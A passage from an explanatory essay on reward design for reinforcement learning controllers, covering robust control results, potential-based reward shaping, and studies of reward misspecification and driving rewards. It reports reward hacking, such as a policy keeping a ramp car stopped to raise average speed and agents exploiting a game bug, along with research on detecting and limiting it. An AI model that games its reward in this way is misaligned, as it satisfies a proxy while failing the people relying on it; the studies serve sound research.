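| 15 m/s | −8.49 | −5.95 | −2.86 | 3.02 | 23.63 |
| 20 m/s | −5.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 3.76 | 20.81 |

RDDPG had the lowest average cost in every wind and on every path. Its advantage over DDPG, the strongest alternative on this path, grew from 1.6 in the lightest wind to 5.2 in the strongest. A controller trained on mostly squared errors can therefore cope with strong disturbances.

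The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the minimax objective. The other four algorithms trained only in winds up to 5 metres per second, because Lee and Lee found that none of them learned a reasonable policy in severe disturbances. RDDPG trained against forces chosen to be harmful, so it may have done better because its training was more relevant.

In light wind, RDDPG achieved a lower cost than the standard algorithms, even though they had trained to minimise this same cost in winds of this strength and RDDPG had trained for a different objective. The standard algorithms had therefore not found the best policy for this cost, so at least part of RDDPG's advantage came from more successful training.

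RDDPG was less accurate than DDPG in calm conditions. In the lightest wind, its average position error on the first path was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.13 for DDPG. At 15 metres per second the two were nearly equal, and at 20 the error across the three paths was about 0.22 metres for RDDPG and 0.36 for DDPG. Lee and Lee think DDPG held its position more closely in light wind but tilted and oscillated more, which left it vulnerable in strong wind.

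They also measured the ratio that H-infinity control is meant to limit, which is the cost divided by the squared disturbance. RDDPG usually had the lowest ratio, but in the strongest wind on the first path its ratio was 140, compared with 77 for DDPG. The ratio is unreliable because a moment of very light wind can make it extremely large.

### Whether to change the reward or the training

If a simulator always sets the motor strength b to 1, squared, absolute and saturating penalties on the error all give the same best gain of 1 on the one-step machine. None of them can prepare the policy for a motor strength that never appears in training. An effort penalty of 0.25 would produce a more cautious gain of 0.8, but the designer must know how much b varies to choose that weight. A designer who knows this can just as easily vary b in the simulator, which also lets a policy with memory learn to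 adapt.

A higher effort penalty also lets the point mass tolerate a longer delay, but only by slowing every movement. If the designer can measure the delay, adding it to the simulator lets the policy learn to act earlier. If the delay varies, the designer can randomise it in the simulator.

The reward needs to change if it ranks outcomes wrongly even when the model is accurate. More varied training would not fix this, because the controller would still optimise the wrong trade-off. If a rare crash matters far more than its contribution to the average cost reflects, the designer can add a crash penalty or use a risk-averse objective.

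Comparing the policy's return with a hand-tuned controller's can help tell these cases apart, provided both run on the machine where the policy failed. Even if the result suggests that the fault lies in the model or the training, changing the reward may still help, as it did for the racing drones, if the old objective required a motion that the real machine could not perform.

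## Rewards for getting closer and the loops they can create

A reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for everything else is hard to get wrong, but it may give a learning algorithm no signal to learn from. Training starts with roughly random actions. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. Every attempt before the first success earns 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish attempts that nearly succeed from those that come nowhere close.

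In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When rewarded only for success, the arm learned to lift the brick, and it learned to stack when each attempt began with the brick already in its gripper, but it never learned the whole task. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, but these become part of the objective and can let some other behaviour earn more reward than completing the task.

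### A bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), which estimates each action's return from the rewards that follow it, had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. In the first experiments, the bicycle earned a reward for riding towards the goal and incurred no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function favoured this behaviour.

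Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for getting further away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets about 40 metres closer during one half of the lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. Each lap earns about 40 points and ends where it began. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points and then nothing more. Circling earns about as much after 25 laps, and the bicycle can keep circling to earn more.

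Circling at the start is still not the best policy under this simplified reward, because riding straight earns 1 point per metre and circling earns about a third of that. With discounting, a perfect optimiser would ride most of the way to the goal before starting to loop. If the real reward was similar, the algorithm had settled on a rewarding loop it found early, so both the reward and the training contributed to the result.

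### The profit from one lap

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of the problem. A bicycle can move between four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each step along the row subtracts 1 point, and the final step to the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for every step forwards along the row.

| Reward | Step forwards | Step back | Forwards and back | From the first position to the goal |
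|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Add 3 for steps forwards | 2 | −1 | 1 | 106 |
| Also subtract 3 for steps back | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the forward bonus alone, every trip forwards and back earns a net 1 point, so without discounting or a time limit, the best policy never goes to the goal. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, the best policy goes back and forth for 996 steps to earn 498 points, then uses the last four to reach the goal and collect the 106. With a discount factor γ below about 0.995, the best policy goes straight to the goal, because the 100 points there are worth more than all future laps.

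Subtracting 3 points for a step back gives a round trip the same total reward it had before the extra rewards were added. The general condition for the undiscounted case, given in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), is that the added rewards must sum to zero around every closed loop.

### Shaping with a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance that always meets this condition. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually higher closer to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

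γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. According to the theorem, adding the extra reward does not change which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

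The term γΦ(s₁) cancels against −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. A sum that collapses like this is called a *telescoping* sum. After N steps, only two terms are left:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first of these terms shrinks to zero if γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the run never ends. The total extra reward is then −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the machine started but not on what it did, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Klassen notes that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal.

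A badly chosen potential cannot change which policy is best, but it can make that policy much harder to find. Klassen points out that learning would be easiest if Φ(s) were the return that the best policy earns from s. The shaped return would then be zero for the best action in every state and negative for all worse actions, so the algorithm would need to look only one step ahead. Westenbroek and colleagues applied a similar idea to their cart and pole, using a cost estimate from simulation as a guide and training with γ set to 0.

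Nobody knows the best return in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. One of Ng's test problems was a grid where an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step subtracts 1 point, so the potential was minus the number of squares remaining to the goal, divided by 0.8.

### How an episode ends

Most training episodes stop after some number of steps, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this term can reverse the ranking of two goals. Suppose a machine starts in a state with zero potential and can enter either of two goal states, which end the episode. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the first ranks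 higher whenever γ is above about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if a time limit ends it. That state can keep its normal potential in episodes that only pass through it.

This correction can look odd. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, there is no discounting, and time runs out 30 metres from the goal. Raising the final potential from −30 to 0 gives the policy 30 points for stopping short. If it started 100 metres away, it had already earned 70 points for getting closer, for a total of 100. A policy that never moved gets all 100 points at the end, so neither has an advantage. But the final points arrive unpredictably for a policy that does not observe the time left, which can make its returns harder to estimate.

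### Where the pressure to go fast comes from

A reward for the distance gained at each step, like the one in drone racing, resembles shaping with a potential of minus the distance, but it leaves out γ and usually does not reset the final potential to zero. Without discounting, the rewards telescope to

starting distance − final distance

A detour adds nothing, because the machine loses points as it moves away and regains them as it returns. Speed adds nothing either.

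The next table compares two machines that travel 100 metres to a target, one at 1 metre per step and the other at 5.

| Reward | 1 metre per step | 5 metres per step |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, no discounting | 100 | 100 |
| Progress, γ = 0.99 | 63 | 91 |
| Progress, no discounting, episode stops after 50 steps | 50 | 100 |
| Progress, no discounting, new target every 100 metres for 200 steps | 200 | 1,000 |
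| Penalty equal to the distance at each step, no discounting | −4,950 | −950 |

The faster machine receives more reward if later rewards count for less, if time may run out, or if reaching one target makes the next one available. A distance penalty at every step favors the faster machine without any of these conditions, because each step of delay adds to the total penalty. The slow machine's total penalty is 5.2 times the fast one's with plain distance and 5.3 times with squared distance, so squaring hardly changes the comparison.

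Discounting also reveals a close relation between progress rewards and distance penalties. If d₀ is the starting distance and d₁, d₂, d₃ are the distances after each step, the discounted progress rewards over an unlimited run add up to

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

Because the starting distance is fixed, maximising discounted progress towards a single target is the same as minimising the discounted absolute distance to it, with a weight of 1 − γ. This weight affects which policies are best only when the reward includes other terms. With γ at 0.99, a progress reward of 1 point per metre is equivalent to a penalty of only 0.01 points per metre of remaining distance at each step, so even a small effort penalty could slow the machine down.

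Using the theorem's exact formula as the whole reward gives the machine no incentive to choose one policy over another. The reward becomes d − γd′, where d is the old distance and d′ the new one, and its discounted total is d₀ for every policy. With γ at 0.99, a machine that stands still 100 metres from its target earns 1 point per step, for a discounted total of 100, the same as it would earn by going there. Exact shaping therefore works only as an addition to a reward that already defines the task.

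*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid walking, makes the same distinction between two uses of Φ. It uses "direct shaping" for a reward equal to the current value of Φ at every step, whereas potential-based shaping rewards an improvement in Φ.

Some recent rewards combine progress with an effort penalty. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026), a simulated infant learns to roll over. It earns 100 times the increase in a measure of how far the roll has progressed, minus 0.02 times the sum of its squared control values, plus a bonus of 500 once the measure reaches 0.95. The progress term adds up to at most about 95 at any speed. If a slower roll takes less squared effort, as a slower trip did for the point mass, the progress and effort terms together favour rolling slowly. Discounting the bonus favours rolling faster. With γ at 0.99,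 for example, reaching the bonus ten steps later reduces its value by 48 points.

### The upside-down brick

Popov and colleagues rewarded their arm for each stage of the stacking task. The arm received 0.125 for reaching the brick (having its fingers around it), 0.25 for grasping it (having it at least 3 centimetres above the table), and 1 for a finished stack. With the grasping reward alone, the arm learned slowly and got no further than grasping. Adding the reward for reaching the brick made the arm learn to grasp much sooner, but it still did not stack. It learned the full task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached its place on the other one.

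While designing these rewards, the researchers found that the arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. They had assumed that the brick could be 3 centimetres up only if the arm was holding it, but an early version of the reward measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which was on the bottom face according to DeepMind (2020). Flipping the brick raised that face to the brick's full height, so the arm could earn the grasping reward without lifting anything.

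In another failure, the arm held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The objective still favoured stacking. For example, if 100 steps remain, holding the brick earns 25 points, while releasing it earns nothing for 10 steps and then 90 points over the 90 steps with a finished stack. The arm experienced the loss from letting go before it had discovered the larger reward for stacking, so this was mainly a training failure, whereas the flipped brick began with a specification error.

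If the 0.25 for grasping were a potential instead, the arm would gain about 0.25 once when it lifted the brick and lose it when it let go. While holding the brick, it would lose 0.0025 per step with γ at 0.99. Flipping the brick would still earn about 0.25 once, because the theorem does not correct a wrong measurement. But that reward could not make flipping the brick better than stacking it, provided the reward for the finished stack was right and the final potential was zero.

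Popov and colleagues also solved the task with a reward only for the finished stack. They started each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already stack the bricks, so some episodes began very close to success. Every training run learned the full task within a million steps. This method avoids the risks of extra rewards, but it needs a human demonstrator or a controller that can already do the task.

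### Learning the potential from data

The theorem leaves the choice of potential to the designer, and the obvious choice can be poor. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) reviews experiments in which rewards based on the straight-line distance to the goal trapped learners in parts of a maze. Distance along the shortest path worked better because it accounts for the walls. Setting potentials automatically can also hinder learning. *RECREG* (2026), a study of safety rules for reinforcement learning, tested one automatic method that made training slightly less stable and led to a worse final policy, although a different potential-based method helped.

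Other projects derive the potential from images or demonstrations. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) searches for a formula that fits a few demonstrations on real robots. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains an image model to predict rewards and uses its output as the potential, alongside a reward for success. On a door-closing task, the predicted reward fell as the expert first moved away and peaked only when the door closed. Using this prediction directly as the reward would penalise the necessary detour, but using it as a potential cannot change the best policy if the theorem holds.

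*Rewarding DINO* cautions that the theorem does not strictly apply, because the model's images show only part of the state. This may be too pessimistic. The telescoping sum needs only one number for each moment. The formula adds that number on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so it cancels even if it is inaccurate. Incomplete images can still make learning harder, since two different situations may look the same.

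The same bookkeeping matters when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training and relies on a 2012 proof that the guarantee still holds. If a state's potential is 5 when the machine arrives, the formula must subtract 5 when it leaves, even if an update has since raised the potential to 8. Subtracting 8 would leave an unintended penalty of 3. Algorithms that reuse old experience can make this error by mixing rewards from different versions of the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of adaptive methods and finds no settled answer to how quickly guidance can change without destabilising the learner.

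### A hopping robot with a missing sensor

In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) learned potentials from recordings of a controller that had better sensors than the learner. One of their tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state consists of 11 numbers. The recorded controller observed all 11, but the learner could not observe the angle of the thigh joint. Without that angle, soft actor-critic achieved less than half its usual performance.

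The recordings can mislead such a learner. A strong push may have worked well because the recorded controller used it only when the thigh was in the right position. An estimate that ignores this will credit the push itself. Juliani and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the return that the learner could achieve. If the recorded controller chose an action with probability P in some observed state, the limit for that action is

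P × (return estimated from the recordings) + (1 − P) × (highest possible return)

For example, if P is 0.7, the estimated return is 10, and the highest possible return is 20, the limit is 13. A state's potential is the highest limit among its actions. For continuous movements, the calculation needs approximations, such as considering only nearby states when estimating the highest possible return.

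Across several simulated robot tasks, this potential led to better performance than either no shaping or potentials from two standard methods that ignore the missing information. Since all the potentials leave the best policy unchanged in theory, the improvement should come from easier learning rather than a different objective. However, the experiments used the approximate calculation, and the proof covers only the exact one.

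### Comparing successes with failures

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, add guidance that is not a difference of potentials. They keep the reward of 1 for success and add a small multiple of

log(frequency in successful episodes / frequency in failed episodes)

The frequencies measure how often a particular state and action occur together at a particular step of the episode. If the pair occurred in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.1. With the percentages reversed, it is about −1.1. A cap limits very large values. In practice, a neural network estimates the ratio by learning to tell successful episodes from failed ones.

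The comparison is specific to each step, so riding in a loop does not automatically earn the same reward again. Returning to a state earns a positive reward only if the state was also more common in successes than in failures at that later step. Tsao and colleagues prove that maximising this reward also maximises success if the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not exactly true of real robots.

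The experiments used the method to improve robot policies that had already been trained in other ways. π₀, a large model that controls robots from images and written instructions, learned roughly twice as fast as with the success reward alone. Real robots also learned faster with the method, and they learned some tasks that they had failed to learn with the success reward alone. But the method needs some successes to compare with the failures. A pretrained robot can supply them, but Popov's untrained arm could not, because it never completed a stack under the success-only reward.

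## Wrong weights, missing variables and unintended behaviour

The bicycle that rode in circles earned points for moving towards its goal, and the robot arm that flipped a brick earned points for the height of one face. In both cases, training raised a *proxy reward*, a formula that stands in for a goal because it is easier to measure or learn from. The *true reward* is the formula that would score behaviour as the designer values it, but designers can rarely write it in full. *Reward hacking* occurs when training produces a policy with a high proxy reward and a low true reward.

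### A definition with two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable*, so a policy change that raises the proxy return cannot lower the true one.

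Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's return is the total value of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
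| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

In the first row, leaving out one room is harmless only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Its true return is 1.5 and its proxy return is 0.5. Cleaning only the attic has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 1, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may choose any random policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

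By this definition, squared error is a hackable proxy for a designer who cares about average distance. A policy that behaves as in the earlier example spends 10 steps 1 unit from the target and 90 steps 0.1 units away, so its squared errors total 10.9 and its distances total 19. Another policy spends 11 steps 1 unit away and 89 exactly on target, so both totals are 11. The first policy scores slightly better under the squared penalty, although its average distance is 73% larger.

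Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the policies it misranks. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. Hackability means that hacking is possible, and only experiments can show how often it happens.

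### Three kinds of error

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran such experiments. They sorted errors in proxy rewards into three kinds:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy contains the right quantities but misjudges their relative importance. Typing a velocity weight of 10 instead of 0.1 for the motor-driven arm would be an error of this kind.
- **A wrong variable.** The proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. Pan and colleagues also put a missing quantity in this group.
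- **Too narrow a scope.** The proxy measures the quantity in only part of the area or period that matters. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tests nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulations. It trains policies on each proxy and scores them on the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the policy drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In a COVID model that uses data from Austin, Texas, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules. In a medical simulator, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes, and in the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane.

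| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Variable | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | yes | yes |
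| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | Weight | no | no |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Variable | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Variable | no | no |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Variable | yes | no |

A wrong weight caused harm in one of four cases, and a wrong variable in three of four. Nine hand-built cases are too few to conclude that one kind of error is generally worse.

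The clearest failure came from rewarding average speed instead of shorter commute time where a ramp joins a highway. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and the policy controls one car on the ramp. If that car merges, all 20 cars slow to 18 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the others continue at 20 and the average speed is 19, so stopping gives a higher proxy reward. Over 1.8 kilometres, merging gives every car a trip of 100 seconds. If the stopped car's trip takes 1,000 seconds, the average trip takes about 136 seconds, even though the other 19 drivers each save 10 seconds.

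Average speed behaves like a saturating cost here. A stopped car lowers the average by at most 1 metre per second, however long it waits, but its commute time keeps growing. The same kind of cap kept large errors from dominating in the PILCO example, but here it lets the controller earn more reward by keeping one car stopped so that the others can move faster.

### When a better learner gives a worse result

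Pan and colleagues studied how these failures depend on the learner's capability, mainly by varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In the traffic simulation, small networks let the ramp car merge. Networks above a certain size stopped it instead, and the true reward dropped sharply. A designer who tested only the small networks would not have found this problem with the reward.

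The COVID policies changed similarly. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. But they imposed them when there were few visible signs of infection, which the true reward penalized as politically damaging. Pan and colleagues call these sudden shifts *phase transitions* and found them with four of the nine proxies.

They also tried three other ways of making the learner more capable:

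| Change | Simulation | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Riverraid, smoothness underweighted | rose | rose at first, then fell |
| Finer steps of acceleration | Traffic | roughly constant | fell |
| More random testing for infection | COVID, political cost ignored | roughly constant | fell slightly |

The Riverraid proxy in this table did no harm when only the network size changed, so a reward can pass one test of this kind and fail another.

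More capability did not always hurt. When the Riverraid reward penalised shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points. Some policies, however, survived without flying by exploiting a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates such failures from flawed rewards because a flawed reward generally needs a new formula, whereas a bug generally needs a change to the simulator. It also describes the boundary as fuzzy, since the reward and the simulator define the task together.

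Whether the glucose result counts as a failure depends on whose values the true reward expresses. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would cover the cost of about 4,200 extra units. They estimated that the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. That is a failure for a patient who cannot afford the insulin, but a patient with good insurance might prefer the supposedly faulty proxy.

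Hacking can occur even when the proxy resembles the true reward. Pan and colleagues correlated the two returns over 30 runs of each policy, and in most cases the correlation was clearly positive despite hacking. They also tested automatic detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, where its chance of rating a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

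### Staying close to a policy that works

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that Skalse and colleagues' definition rejects nearly every proxy anyone would use. In their account, a designer chooses a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking a quantity that rises and falls with the goal during that behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, faster cars mean shorter commutes.

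Their definition therefore needs a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves, so a mediocre result that still beats the base policy does not count as hacking.

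Laidlaw and colleagues reused Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and added a language model trained on human preferences. In all four, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than it started. This confirms the central finding of Pan and colleagues, but in the same three simulations, not on real machines.

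The correlation also limits how much damage optimisation can do. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. Then

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. A new policy can raise the average error only by spending its time differently. Let D² be the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the squared relative change in how often each state and action occurs. The average error can then rise by at most D, so

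gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × D] / r

If the proxy gain is 1, r = 0.8 and D = 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125. If D increases to 2, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.25 under the formula. Raising r to 0.95 while keeping D = 2 guarantees a gain of about 0.40, so a better proxy permits a larger departure from the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy reward minus a penalty for this divergence. The penalty improved the true reward in every environment they tested. It was also easier to tune than the usual penalty, which compares only the probabilities of individual actions and ignores which states the policy reaches.

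The method needs a base policy that already works tolerably, and it discourages solutions very different from that policy. If the base policy for a weak pendulum only leans the rod to one side, it never visits the states near the top. Any swing-up policy then has infinite divergence from the base policy, so the penalty rules out the best solution along with the hacks.

### A robot that stayed away from its button

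For a robot that works by touching things, the weight on collisions is especially hard to choose. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, trained a simulated Panda robot arm to press a button on a box. The reward at each step was

0.001 × (1 − tanh(distance to the button)) + 2.5 × depth of the press − 0.2 × tanh(F/20)

where F is the force of the hardest collision with the box, not counting the button. They then raised the collision penalty well above its normal weight of 0.2. With Domino, an existing method that trains several different policies at once, the resulting policies avoided the box entirely and earned returns near zero.

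This may be because the formula rewards approaching the button far less than it penalises collisions. If distances are in metres, being at the button rather than half a metre away adds less than 0.0005 to the reward per step. Even at the normal weight, one step of collision with F = 20 subtracts 0.15, which cancels about 330 steps of that gain. Until the arm happens to press the button, it mostly receives penalties near the box, and a higher collision weight makes this worse.

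But touching the button itself carries no penalty. A clean press earns the same reward at any collision weight, so if the arm can press cleanly, a higher weight does not make staying away the best policy. Braun and colleagues confirmed that better policies existed with their own method, which searches over whole arm movements and then trains policies that start from the best ones. Under the same raised penalty, all of its policies pressed the button, though with lower returns than before.

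The timid behaviour was therefore mainly a training failure that the weight triggered. A robot can evidently become timid without squared errors, since no term in this reward squares a distance and the collision penalty even levels off.

### Testing a driving reward before training

A collision penalty can also be too small. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions. Most of them require no training, and two compare the returns of whole trips.

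A designer can check a driving reward function against outcomes whose ranking people agree on. A successful trip should have the highest return, staying parked a lower one, and a crash the lowest. The designer can also find the *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, and compare it with the risk that people would accept.

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip takes 20 minutes. The reward is 1 point for every 100 metres of progress, minus 1 point per minute, and minus 100 points for a crash, which ends the trip.

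| Outcome | Progress | Time | Crash | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trip | 100 | −20 | 0 | 80 |
| Parked for 20 minutes | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Crash halfway | 50 | −10 | −100 | −60 |

The ranking is right. If the car crashes on a fraction p of its trips, always halfway, driving and parking are equally good when

80(1 − p) − 60p = −20

which gives p = 100/140, or 71%. Driving therefore earns more than staying parked even if the car crashes about once every 9 kilometres. The same numbers also set the price of haste. Arriving a minute earlier is worth 1 point, which offsets an additional crash risk of about 0.7%.

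If the designer would accept one crash per million kilometres, p must be about 0.00001, or one crash in 100,000 trips. The crash penalty then has to be around 10 million points, which is 100,000 times the progress reward for a complete trip. This penalty expresses the right trade-off but is difficult to learn from, because crashes at the acceptable rate are rare and each one would shift the estimated returns enormously. Early in training, when crashes are common, the policy might learn to keep the car parked, like the arm that avoided its button.

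If the crash penalty is small enough, the reward can rank crashing above staying parked. With a penalty of 10, a car that drives 500 metres and crashes after one minute has a return of −6, compared with −20 for a car that stays parked. Any reward that consists only of penalties carries the same risk, whether or not it squares the distance.

Knox and colleagues examined 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Most of the rewards, and often all of them, failed the first three checks, which cover the ranking, the indifference point and unsafe reward shaping. In 13 of the papers, the reward encouraged an outcome and also a driving style, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

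### Rewards tuned to one learner

Another check is for *trial-and-error reward design*, in which the designer trains a policy, watches what it does, adjusts the reward and repeats. Knox and colleagues found this practice throughout the driving papers and warn that its consequences are largely unexamined. They think designers should use what they observe only to measure outcomes better, or to tune shaping terms kept separate from the true reward.

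A reward designed by trial and error can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed this with computational experiments in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They also observed expert practitioners designing rewards and found the same overfitting.

The traffic results show one way this can happen. A designer who tunes the average-speed reward with a small network will see cars merge properly and keep the reward, but someone who later uses it with a larger network will get a car that never leaves the ramp. Changing the discount factor can also make a reward that seemed to work produce unintended behaviour, as it did with Klassen's bonus for forward steps.

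Booth and colleagues also found that the experts tended to judge how good each state and action was in isolation, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the total reward. Suppose a designer gives a car 0 points per minute for being parked, 1 for driving, and 10 once for arriving. Each number looks sensible on its own, but a 20-minute trip earns 30 points, while driving around for an hour without arriving earns 60. Checking the returns of whole trips, as Knox and colleagues recommend, would reveal the problem.

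### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as code. Eureka, an early system, generated hundreds of candidates and selected those that performed best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a poor reward as a bug to diagnose. Its main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write shaping rewards for MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with tasks such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

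They found two common faults. In *reward flooding*, a bonus repeats so often that it outweighs the reward for finishing the task. If finishing earns 1 point and carrying the key earns 0.2 per step, a policy that holds the key for 100 steps earns 20 points without opening the door. The other common fault was misunderstanding the interface, such as what a field in the program's data means. Rewards too weak to guide learning were rarer and harder to identify.

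To diagnose a reward, the system trains a policy for 500 episodes and applies simple rules. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests flooding. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, the shaping may be too weak. The language model then uses the measurements and the diagnosis to revise its code, up to three times. A full training run of 3,000 episodes follows.

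On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 97.6% after this process. On KeyCorridor, it was 31.2% with the model's first attempt and 86.7% after revision, although the results varied widely between runs. On easier tasks, the generated rewards could lower the success rate. On LavaGap, it was 64% without shaping, 38% with the first attempt and 54% after revision.

Further tests cast doubt on whether the diagnosis caused most of the improvement. Giving the model a fixed list of typical faults, instead of a diagnosis of its own reward, recovered much of the improvement. Wang, Tang and colleagues then compared first attempts with revisions on two tasks, using three language models, including the much larger Claude Opus 5. The models received the same interface information and warnings for both. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for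 multiple comparisons.

Generating several rewards and selecting among them was also competitive when given the same number of model calls and training episodes. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation of the success rate was 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards, but only 0.3 points between training runs with the same reward. This helps to explain the result, because when some rewards work almost perfectly and others almost never, a few extra attempts will often include a good one.

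The diagnostic rules transferred poorly to continuous control. Two simulated running and hopping robots had no pass-or-fail measure of success, so the flooding rule wrongly flagged rewards that were simply high. Replacing it with a rule about the trend in returns stopped these false alarms but did not reliably improve the robots' movement. Most of the controllers discussed earlier also learn from rewards at every step, so a designer would have to define success separately for each before such a rule could work.

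### The price of each remedy

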